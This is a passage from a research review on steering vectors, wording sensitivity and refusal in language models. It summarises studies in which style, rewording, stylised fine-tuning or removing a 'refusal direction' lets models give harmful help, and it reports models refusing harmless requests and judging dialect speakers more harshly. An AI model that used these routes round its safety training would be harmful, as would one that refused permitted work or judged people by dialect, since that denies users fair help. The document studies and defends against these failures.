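Both models process the same text, so its content should largely cancel out. The researchers do the same with the informal texts and reverse the sign of the result. They keep the eight directions in which the differences vary most and combine them using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Unusual texts affect this median less than they affect an average.

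The main experiment steered how advanced the answers were. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose answers GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 for difficulty and scientific accuracy.

| Method | Steered towards complex: difficulty / accuracy | Steered towards simple: difficulty / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CAA, last token | 5.37 / 8.19 | 4.18 / 7.58 |
| CAA, average over tokens | 8.00 / 7.91 | 2.85 / 6.59 |
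| Causal-Steer without the same-text comparison | 7.90 / 7.95 | 2.85 / 6.67 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 / 8.59 | 2.77 / 6.85 |

Causal-Steer has the widest range of difficulty, and it is more accurate than the version of CAA that averages over tokens. But most of its gain in range over ordinary CAA comes from averaging over tokens, which widens the range from 1.2 points to 5.2. Causal-Steer's other steps increase it only to 5.7.

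Comparing the models on the same text also doesn't guarantee a vector free of content. The comparison removes the content of that text, but not the content associations the adapter learned from its training set. If most of the formal training texts were about law, the adapter could learn to shift every text towards law, and the subtraction would preserve this shift. The training objective could encourage the shift, because topic would help distinguish the two sets. Wegmann and colleagues found the same problem in embeddings trained on authorship.

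Steering works well for formality. Causal-Steer scored 8.61 for formality when steering towards formal answers and 2.22 when steering away from them, and the answers scored 9.84 and 9.38 for relevance. But a relevant answer can still state different facts. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards simple answers produced a score of only 4.06 for scientific accuracy. A rival method that blends the weights of two fine-tuned models scored 7.26 for accuracy, although its answers were somewhat harder (2.96 for difficulty, compared with 1.92).

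In one of the researchers' own examples, the physics changes along with the style, though they present it as a smooth change from accessible to technical language. The question is whether magnetic or electric fields influence space and time. The simplest answer says the fields do not directly change spacetime, while a more advanced one says strong fields can slightly alter its geometry.

Other researchers try to clean a vector after building it. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the main directions of variation among 100 maths questions as a content subspace and projects it out of vectors for reasoning behaviour. When the subspace had four directions, a probe identified a question's subject 14 percentage points more accurately from it than from the rest of the hidden state. But removing the subspace improved steering by only 0.8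 points beyond the gain from choosing better examples. The probe shows that the subspace contains content, but not whether this is the content that had leaked into the vectors. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on a large collection of steering vectors to split them into component directions, then steers with each component to see what it does.

### Does a change of style make answers less true?

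*StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering a model's style makes its answers less truthful. The researchers steered Qwen1.5-14B-Chat towards the style of Shakespeare or of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel, and asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. No birds can add numbers as well as humans, but when asked which birds can, a model steered towards Shakespeare credited parrots, magpies and canaries with some ability.

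To find the cause, they trained probes on each attention head. Some heads distinguished both stylised from ordinary answers and true from false ones. In these heads, the average differences for style and truth overlapped more than in other heads, a moderate effect (p = 0.01). Style and truth directions from different heads were nearly at right angles.

StyliTruth steers style and truth together. In attention heads that serve only one of them, it steers along that property's main directions. In heads that serve both, it finds a style subspace, projects it out of the differences between true and false answers, and steers truth along the main directions of what remains. It adjusts the steering strength for each token according to how far the current hidden state is from the average for the desired property.

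The table shows the results for the Chinese novel. The style score is so low because it is the product of three scores between 0 and 1, for intensity, preservation of meaning and fluency. The last column is the share of answers that were both true and informative.

| Steering | Style score | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.68 |
| CAA | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| StyliTruth without separate subspaces | 0.11 | 0.32 |
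| StyliTruth with one strength for all tokens | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| StyliTruth | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Ordinary steering more than halved the share of true and informative answers, and StyliTruth recovered about half of the loss. StyliTruth also preserved meaning better, scoring 0.66 against 0.49 for CAA. For the Shakespeare style, the share of true and informative answers was 0.14 with CAA and 0.39 with StyliTruth. Separating the subspaces was not enough by itself, because doing so with a fixed steering strength worked less well than adjusting the strength without separating them.

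The separation also works in only one direction. Suppose truth lies along c = (1, 0) and style along f = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting f out of c gives (0.64, −0.48), and adding this new vector leaves the component along f unchanged. But the style vector itself is unaltered, so adding f still raises the component along c by 0.6. If later layers read truth along c, changing the style will still disturb it.

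The projection may also remove a lot of information. The researchers argue that it removes little because the style subspace is small compared with the whole space, but they got their best results with 64 directions per head, and each head in this model has only 128 dimensions.

Style steering can also reduce the general quality of answers. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) found a direction for each style by running the same 10,000 instructions with and without a prompt asking for that style, so that the topics matched. They then changed the model's weights to amplify the direction. Across eight styles, including sad, poetic, concise and French, 95 per cent of Llama 3 8B's answers had the right style, but their average quality fell from 7.89 to 7.13 out of 10. Prompting for the style instead worked 99 per cent of the time, with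 an average quality of 7.62. GPT-4 judged quality against an ordinary answer, so answers in a style such as rap may have lost marks for the style itself, but this would affect both methods.

### Grammar, language and length

Grammar is a stricter test than literary style because its categories are well defined. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied tense (past, present or future) and aspect, which distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving" and "she has driven". English can combine any tense with any aspect, so a model could in principle encode the two separately.

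One study used 1,543 labelled sentences to find a direction for each tense and aspect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction from past to future had a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the direction from perfect to progressive. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about that size.

The researchers then steered the models during the generation of whole sentences. At the best layer and strength, Llama wrote open-ended sentences in the target tense, without repetition or missing verbs, 94 per cent of the time, and Qwen 2.5 7B 96 per cent of the time. For aspect, the figures were 66 and 51 per cent. Steering was harder when the prompt gave the model a pattern to follow, such as repeating a sentence. The best result on such tasks was 73 per cent, for tense, and the worst was 18 per cent, for aspect. Badly chosen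 settings changed the topic of the sentence or made the text break down, so using a nearly orthogonal direction did not prevent side effects on content.

Language is probably the easiest aspect of form to separate from content, since translations provide many well-matched pairs. Srivastav used up to 20,000 pairs of sentences from United Nations documents, found the 150 main directions of variation at each layer, and chose the one that best separated the two languages. Adding this direction changed the output language in seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The best layers depended on the model, the two languages and which of them was the target. Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it, but between Chinese and Spanish, neither target was consistently easier.

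To test whether content survived the switch, Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 multiple-choice science questions in English and steered its reasoning into Chinese.

| Condition | Reasoned in Chinese | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 92.0% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% |

Most of the accuracy lost under moderate steering was due to answers in an invalid format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5 per cent were correct, about the same as without steering. However, the model may have kept to the format more often on easier questions. Under strong steering, no answer was valid. Srivastav also examined 18 answers that had switched from Chinese to English and remained coherent. A language model judged that 13 preserved the facts and two contradicted the original answer.

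Kang and colleagues combined a language vector with a vector for short answers, adding each at the layer where it worked best. The vectors were nearly at right angles, but combining them was less reliable than prompting the model for a short answer in the target language. The vectors overlapped slightly in later layers, especially for languages whose text the model splits into more tokens. The language vector may therefore contain some information about length, much as the formality vector in the numerical example contained some information about topic.

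One of the answers presented as a success also lost content. A user asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is. Steered towards short German answers, Llama replied that vaccines protect against infections, then added "no infection: no illness, no pain" in faulty German. The reply is short and on topic, but it explains neither how vaccines work nor what herd immunity is.

### When steering works at all

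Some properties are much easier to steer than others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tried to predict this from the texts that researchers use to build a vector. They studied six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and measured how much a model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio:

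SNR = |v|² / (total variance within D₊ + total variance within D₋)

Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, or 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found a similar relationship in 36 datasets. When the two sets were well separated along the line connecting their averages, steering had a larger effect and moved fewer examples in the wrong direction.

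A high ratio shows that two sets of texts differ consistently, but not that they differ only in the intended property. In the formality example, the balanced sets have an SNR of 4 / 8 = 0.5. The unbalanced sets have a longer vector and less variety of topic within each set, so their SNR is 9.76 / 5.12 = 1.9. Their ratio is almost four times as high, even though topic contaminates their vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that, in artificial data, the ratio closely tracked how well a vector matched the true direction. But they drew the unrelated features at random, so these features did not systematically favour one set as topic does here.

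Steering can also fail because of the text that the model is writing. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured a concept by the total probability of the next words that express it. For a small push, they showed that

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the push affects the model's output overall. Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 50 per cent and about 0.1 when P is 1 per cent. Alignment is the correlation between the words the push promotes and the words that express the concept.

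In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. Low alignment could make a vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The best direction for a concept also varied with the text. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A fixed vector is a compromise between these directions, so testing it on a few prompts shows little about its effect on others.

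Difference-of-means vectors had 26 per cent more capacity than linear probes and 90 per cent more than random directions. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Some of what an ordinary probe detects is therefore of little use for steering.

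They also found that, as long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to the 2.5 per cent of tokens that were already most likely. Steering mostly raises the probability of continuations that the context already supports, which may help keep a text on topic. But 2.5 per cent of a 100,000-token vocabulary is 2,500 tokens, which could easily include a wrong name or number.

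In some cases, a difference-of-means vector does no better than chance. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models descriptions in which an object had one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief or a memory, and tried to make the models switch from the real colour to the other one. In Qwen2.5-3B, a hand-built vector succeeded 48 per cent of the time, but 20 random vectors of the same length succeeded between 16 and 58 per cent of the time. Comparing the hand-built vector with only one random vector could have made it look either very effective or useless.

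They then replaced part of one example's hidden state with the matching part from another, and trained a subspace so that this swap would change the answer. In one run, swapping along the hand-built difference-of-means direction or a random one worked 58 per cent of the time. A learned direction worked 88 per cent of the time, and a learned four-dimensional subspace worked every time. The information was in the hidden state, but the difference of means had not found the part the model used. Optimising a subspace for its effect makes steering more powerful, but does not by itself stop the steering from changing other things.

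### Side effects on refusal

A vector for an unrelated property can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors built with CAA on models from several families and of several sizes. They found that steering could raise the success rate of attacks on a model's safety training by up to 57 per cent, depending on the direction of steering. The effects were larger in larger models.

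The researchers linked the problem to interference with refusal. Removing the refusal-related part of each vector reduced the problem but did not fully restore the models' original safety. Steering also made models refuse more harmless requests, so it did not simply make them more permissive.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a more successful repair. Its method searches for the direction whose removal best restores safety, instead of assuming that the damage lies along a known refusal direction. It also requires the vector to keep its intended effect and limits false refusals. Removing a single direction from the steering vector greatly reduced the damage, even for kinds of attack not used in the search. The harmful and useful parts of these vectors were therefore largely separable, although finding the harmful part required measuring safety directly.

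Overlap with refusal may not explain all the damage, since *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that even steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to between 1 and 13 per cent. Safety tests of steering vectors therefore need random directions as controls. However, Xu and Sheng found that their style-edited models were about as safe as the originals, so not every change of style has a large effect.

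### Specificity in both directions

There is less evidence on whether content vectors leave style alone than on whether style vectors leave content alone. Shen and colleagues first steered a model's style, then had it write again with truth steering. The style score fell from 0.12 to 0.02, while the share of true and informative answers rose only from 33 to 35 per cent. But the second pass had no style steering, so the model may have returned to its usual style regardless of the truth vector.

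Wang and colleagues provide clearer evidence that steering style can also change content, and the reverse. When they steered formality and conceptual complexity together, increasing either one tended to raise the score for the other. They consider this association natural because advanced material and formal language often occur together. But a user who wants a formal explanation for a beginner needs to control the two separately.

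Interventions can be more specific, at least when separating two kinds of content. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that assigned objects to people by colour. Intervening on one learned subspace always changed the colour the model reported and never changed the person it chose. Intervening on another always changed the person, but also changed the reported colour 32 per cent of the time. In Falcon3-3B, intervening on the equivalent of the first subspace also changed the person 49 per cent of the time, so even this separation was not reliable.

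Current steering vectors can usually change a chosen aspect of form while keeping the answer on topic, and language steering at moderate strength can preserve most of a model's accuracy. However, steering vectors do not reliably preserve individual facts, and studies of style have not shown that style and content can each be changed without affecting the other. Researchers who use a style vector to test whether a safeguard depends on wording therefore need to check that the vector has not also changed the content of the request.

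## How much does wording alone change what a model does?

Steering changes a model's hidden states. A simpler experiment changes only the wording of the prompt and compares the answers. This directly tests how much the model's behaviour depends on wording.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

As part of a larger experiment, Shaib and colleagues asked a model the nonsensical question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and it answered "France". They suspected that models learn to associate certain templates (sequences of parts of speech) with certain subject areas. Such an association is a spurious correlation if the template is much more common in one subject area than in the training data as a whole but has nothing to do with the task.

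To control what the models learned, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a book belongs to. They gave each kind of fact its own template and worded all the templates neutrally, so that each said only that two things were connected. For countries, the sentence was of the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on these sentences, then asked the models to supply the last word in five versions:

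- Exact: the wording used in training.
- Synonym: the same template with words of similar meaning, such as "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to".
- Antonym: the same template with words of opposite meaning.
- Disfluent: the same template with random words, such as "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under".
- Paraphrase: the same meaning in a different template.

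They also tested each version with a template from another subject area, for example by stating a fact about a country in the pattern used for genres. The table shows accuracy with a template from the right subject area, then from another.

| Version | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
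| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Using the wrong template cut the largest model's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.40, even though the sentence still meant only that the two things were connected. Larger models handled paraphrases better than smaller ones did, but not templates from other areas.

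The antonym results are the main evidence that syntax can override meaning. The models completed a sentence with "France" about as often when it denied that Paris has anything to do with France as when it affirmed the connection. This suggests that they were responding to the familiar pattern rather than the meaning.

However, the antonym version for countries was "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking detachment means being attached, so "France" remains a reasonable answer. The disfluent sentences also kept the template, yet accuracy on them was very low, so the models must have used the words as well as the sequence of parts of speech.

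Another difficulty is that the neutral wording doesn't specify which fact the sentence is about. When a sentence about Catalonia used the pattern for saying what kind of thing something is, a model completed it with "province" instead of "Spain". The researchers counted this as an error, but the training had made the pattern the best clue to which fact they wanted. The experiment shows that models readily learn to link a sentence pattern with a subject area, but not that they would follow the pattern if the wording clearly called for something else.

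A test on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, is more convincing on this point because the rewording reversed the question. When asked what the attitude of a cheerful message was not, the model answered "positive". On similar questions, using templates that had worked in their original wording, it gave the original answer half the time.

In the same tests, several existing models were much less accurate with templates from other subject areas. With synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of messages was 0.69 with templates from the right area and 0.36 with others. But the researchers didn't know which templates these models had seen in training, so they counted a template as belonging to the right area if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. A model will usually do worse on prompts similar to those it has already got wrong, whatever the reason, so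 these gaps are weak evidence about the effect of syntax. The paper also reports that sentence patterns learned in training can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### One request in five wordings

Safety tests usually present each harmful request in one standard wording, called the canonical prompt. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured how much such tests miss. They took 370 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared four other versions of each: a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question.

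Five models received the same texts, once each, at a temperature of 0, which makes answers least random. Claude, an AI model whose developer had no models in the test, judged whether each answer gave useful help with the harmful request. The table shows the percentage of requests that received such help. The first two columns allow one attempt per request, and the third allows five, one in each wording.

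| Model | Canonical prompt | Worst single wording | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

No wording was the most dangerous for every model. Averaged over the five models, the canonical prompt led to harmful help 12.4 per cent of the time, and the other wordings did so between 7.9 and 12.5 per cent of the time. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the canonical prompt were statistically significant, and in most of those the other wording led to harmful help less often. Rewording changed which requests the models answered more than how many. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused some wordings but not others for 38.6 per cent of the requests, and the two GPT models did so for 15 to 18 per cent.

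The last column can never be lower than the one before it, and five attempts could find more failures by chance. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues sent the canonical prompt five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 worded its answer differently in 98 per cent of the repeats, but no request that had been safe became unsafe in either model. Rewording made 9.2 per cent of requests newly unsafe for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, so randomness is unlikely to explain the difference. In ordinary use, where word choice is more random, repeated attempts would probably find further failures.

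The researchers warn that three of the four rewordings came from the same machine-translation tools, whose quirks might affect all three. The five versions are therefore not five independent samples of how people write. One wording revealed on average 53 per cent of the unsafe answers found with all five, and three revealed 85 per cent, but these figures apply only to this set of wordings. The indirect questions, which another language model wrote, revealed failures that the other wordings missed for 1.1 to 4.6 per cent of requests in the three models with reported figures.

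Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. Of 250 harmless prompts, between 6 and 18 per cent were answered in their canonical wording but refused in at least one other wording. The harmless prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the models' decisions are unstable in general, and that rewording doesn't only weaken refusals.

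### Style and safety training

One possible cause of this instability is that models learn to associate certain styles with harmless requests. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, studied this by dividing requests into a style pattern and a core. "Create a list of healthy snacks", for example, consists of the pattern "create a list of" and the core "healthy snacks". They used GPT-4o to divide 2,134 harmful requests from seven test sets in this way, then sent the full requests and the cores to 36 models. They defined inflation as

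inflation = attack success rate with the full request − attack success rate with the core alone

where the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, counting each wording as one attempt. If a model answered 20 of 100 full requests and 12 of the 100 cores, the inflation would be 8 percentage points. It was positive for 32 of the 36 models. Mistral models had the most, while Llama and Gemma models had little or even negative inflation.

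The researchers then compared inflation with attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. For each request, they subtracted the average weight on the core from the average weight on the style words. Models with a larger difference tended to have more inflation. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.456 (1 would mean identical rankings), and it was absent in two of the seven test sets. Models from the same family also share much of their training, which could affect both attention and safety.

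A training experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, either in varied styles or all asking for a list or a poem. This made the model less safe, as earlier studies of harmless training had found. The effect was greatest when harmful requests asked for the same style as the training examples, and smaller when some training examples had no style words.

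After the model was trained on lists, harmful requests for a list succeeded more often, even when they were worded differently from the training requests. The effect was much smaller when the training and test requests shared only an opening word such as "Create". The model had therefore come to treat requests for a list as safer, however the user phrased them.

This suggested a defence called SafeStyle, which adds a few examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data, with the harmful requests rewritten to match the style of the other data. The researchers added 50 such examples to 10,000 instructions in one style. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, for harmful requests in that style.

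| Style of the training data | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the style made the most difference for Shakespearean English, followed by legal documents and poems, and hardly any difference for lists. It also made little difference when the training data were diverse. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a general collection of instructions, the attack success rate was 4.5 points lower than before with SafeStyle and 3.7 points lower with ordinary safety examples.

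A rival method, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the first words of an answer, also kept Llama's rates from rising more than 0.6 points in any of the six styles. But the model usually learned the new style less well than with SafeStyle. After training on poems, for instance, a measure of how often judges preferred the model's answers rose 12.2 points with this method and 16.6 with SafeStyle.

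SafeStyle breaks the link between a particular style and harmless requests. This is narrower than teaching a model to ignore style, and a developer has to know which styles the training data contain. The method did generalise somewhat. When it was used in fine-tuning on news stories or legal documents, the average attack success rate across six styles was slightly lower than before fine-tuning, though ordinary safety examples worked almost as well.

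### The same message in another dialect

Dialect is an aspect of form that people keep from one request to the next, so a model that responds to it can treat whole groups of users differently. Sociolinguists study how people react to dialect with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

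Researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and another beginning "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, they asked what someone who says this tends to be like. The adjectives GPT-4 associated most with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, its top adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant".

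In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

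These percentages combine two sets of tweets. One has 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and the other has unrelated tweets in each dialect. The second set is more realistic but doesn't isolate wording, because its tweets may also differ in topic. Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results across the two sets.

Neither larger models nor training on human feedback solved the problem. The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received such training, and rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they mentioned African Americans directly, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect differed, the average did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The two models may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that training a model to respond well to explicit mentions of a group does not improve how it responds to the group's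 dialect.

Later studies found similar biases in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs and asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent, polite and articulate. The gap widened when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants, and generally widened again when the prompt named the dialects.

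Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the score that the standard version had received. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but not consistently when they compared the two versions side by side. A model can therefore pass a test that shows it one wording at a time and still favor one when it compares the two.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, studied housing decisions with ten open models. They took 260 of the same pairs of tweets, in African American and standard American English, and added versions in standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured how probable a model considered an adjective such as "lazy" as a description of a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate who had written the message. For each adjective,

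q = log P(adjective | message in the dialect) − log P(adjective | message in standard American English)

A q of 0 means that the dialect makes no difference. For negative adjectives, q averaged 0.154 for African American English, so these adjectives were about 17 per cent more probable after a message in that dialect than after the same message in standard American English (e^0.154 ≈ 1.17). They were about 13 per cent more probable for Nigerian Pidgin and 15 per cent less probable for standard Nigerian English.

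The effects of dialect are small. Abdullah and Orji also replaced the messages with trivial facts, such as whether someone likes red or blue, and found that dialect changed the scores only modestly more than those facts did. After messages in Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable as descriptions of a roommate, which is hard to explain as a stereotype.

Unfamiliar text may be part of the explanation, because African American English and Pidgin were much harder for the models to predict than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English was the easiest to predict, but a language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, so those messages may have been unusually predictable for other models too. For African American English, negative adjectives rose more than their positive opposites, so unfamiliarity is probably not the whole explanation.

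There is less evidence that dialect affects refusals. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked the open model Gemma 3 12B to complete 2,219 sentence openings on subjects such as politics and religion. They either wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish (Singapore English), or wrote it in standard English and stated that the user was Black, white or Singaporean. They conclude that dialect bypasses the model's safeguards.

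Haq and Saldías's counts support a different conclusion. About 98 per cent of what they classed as refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The plain standard English instruction produced 95 evasions, African American English slightly more at 116, and Singlish 16. Prompts in which the user claimed to be Black produced 630, and those with the other two stated identities produced 848 in total. The main difference was therefore between prompts with and without a personal introduction. Haq and Saldías also used only one wording of the instruction per dialect, so the low count for Singlish might be due to that particular sentence.

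### When is a reworded request still the same request?

Rewording a request tests whether a model depends on wording only if the meaning stays the same. Zhou and colleagues used Claude to check whether each version preserved the original intent. It approved 91.9 per cent of the paraphrases, 93.8 per cent of the translations and 94.1 per cent of the mixed-language versions, but only 82.4 per cent of the indirect questions, some of which had turned a specific request into an abstract one. Excluding the versions that failed this check made little difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that received harmful help in at least one wording fell from 27.8 to 25.9 per cent.

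Claude judged both the rewordings and the models' answers, so if it misread what a request meant, both sets of judgements could be affected. In the Zhou study, a person labelled 185 of the answers and agreed closely with Claude, but this did not test Claude's judgements of intent. The American dialect studies have a different safeguard, because people wrote the standard English version in each pair of tweets.

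Xiao and colleagues had a harder task, because they removed words instead of replacing them. They used a second model to check that the core meant the same as the full request, and inspected 100 examples by hand. But some of the removed "style" words specified what the user wanted, such as a computer program or detailed instructions. Reducing "Write a program that sorts my photos by date" to "sort photos by date" keeps the topic but drops the request for a program, so a model could reasonably respond differently.

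The core is also often a fragment. Given only "healthy snacks", a model might ask what the user wants to know, and a safety test would count a similar reply to a harmful fragment as safe. Some of the inflation may therefore come from turning a fragment into a clear request. But this can't explain all of it. When the researchers added six styles to the same 50 cores, asking for a list raised the average attack success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, while asking for Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7, even though both additions turn a fragment into a full request.

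Rewording can also make a request harder to understand. If a model misreads a harmful request, its answer may be useless and so count as safe, even though the model hasn't recognised the harm. Researchers can detect this by rewording ordinary questions in the same way and checking whether the model still answers them correctly. The Zhou study used harmless prompts for a related purpose, but it counted refusals and did not report whether the answers were right.

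### When is wording fair evidence of intent?

Two requests can ask for the same thing but give different evidence about the person asking. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people who ask a certain question intend harm, and that they are three times as likely as everyone else to use a particular phrase. Seeing the phrase then raises the probability that someone intends harm from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. If a model refused whenever it saw the phrase, about 97 per cent of its refusals would be to people who intend no harm, and anyone who did intend harm could avoid the refusal by choosing other words.

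Dialect is a worse basis for such judgements. A dialect may be more common among people who discuss certain topics, as in the unmatched tweets used by Hofmann and colleagues, but a model can take the topic into account directly. When the meaning is the same, the dialect gives no good reason to think that a defendant is guilty or a tenant unreliable. People also can't be expected to change how they speak to get a fair answer.

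Some changes in wording also change the content, so they deserve a different response. Someone who asks how to get into a locked house and adds that the owner mustn't find out has revealed something about their purpose. Similarly, a worried homeowner might ask how burglars usually get in, but a request for a plan to enter a particular house is much more suspicious. A model that answers the question about burglars but refuses to provide the plan is responding to a difference in content, and a paraphrase test that treated the two requests as the same would wrongly count this as a failure.

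## Why can a model recognise harm and still fail to refuse?

A harmful request can get past a model's safety training because the model fails to recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Rewording the request could cause either failure. Fixing the first requires a better representation of content, while fixing the second requires making refusals depend on the representation the model already has.

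*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found both failures in assistants that process both images and text. It compared the models' refusals with their answers to questions about what was harmful in each request. The models refused 50.2 per cent of the requests they understood to be harmful and 24.4 per cent of the rest. They were about twice as likely to refuse when they understood the harm, but still failed to refuse about half the time. To find out why, researchers have looked for separate signs of harm and refusal in models' hidden states.

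### The refusal direction

Much of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A chat model receives each instruction inside a template, whose closing tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. For each layer and closing token, the researchers computed the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. From the resulting vectors, they chose the one that best prevented refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little effect on anything else.

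Projecting this refusal direction out of every hidden state made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Later studies found more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) identified families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, and most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. But steering along any of them had much the same effect, as the model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. A single direction can therefore control refusal without containing everything the model represents about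 it.

It is also unclear what the original direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and almost none of the harmless ones, so the two sets differed in both harm and refusal. Subtracting one set's average from the other's therefore mixes harm with refusal, just as an unbalanced set of texts mixes topic into a formality vector.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

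Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to separate harm from refusal. They collected harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, then checked whether the hidden states for these instructions were closer to those for refused harmful instructions or accepted harmless ones.

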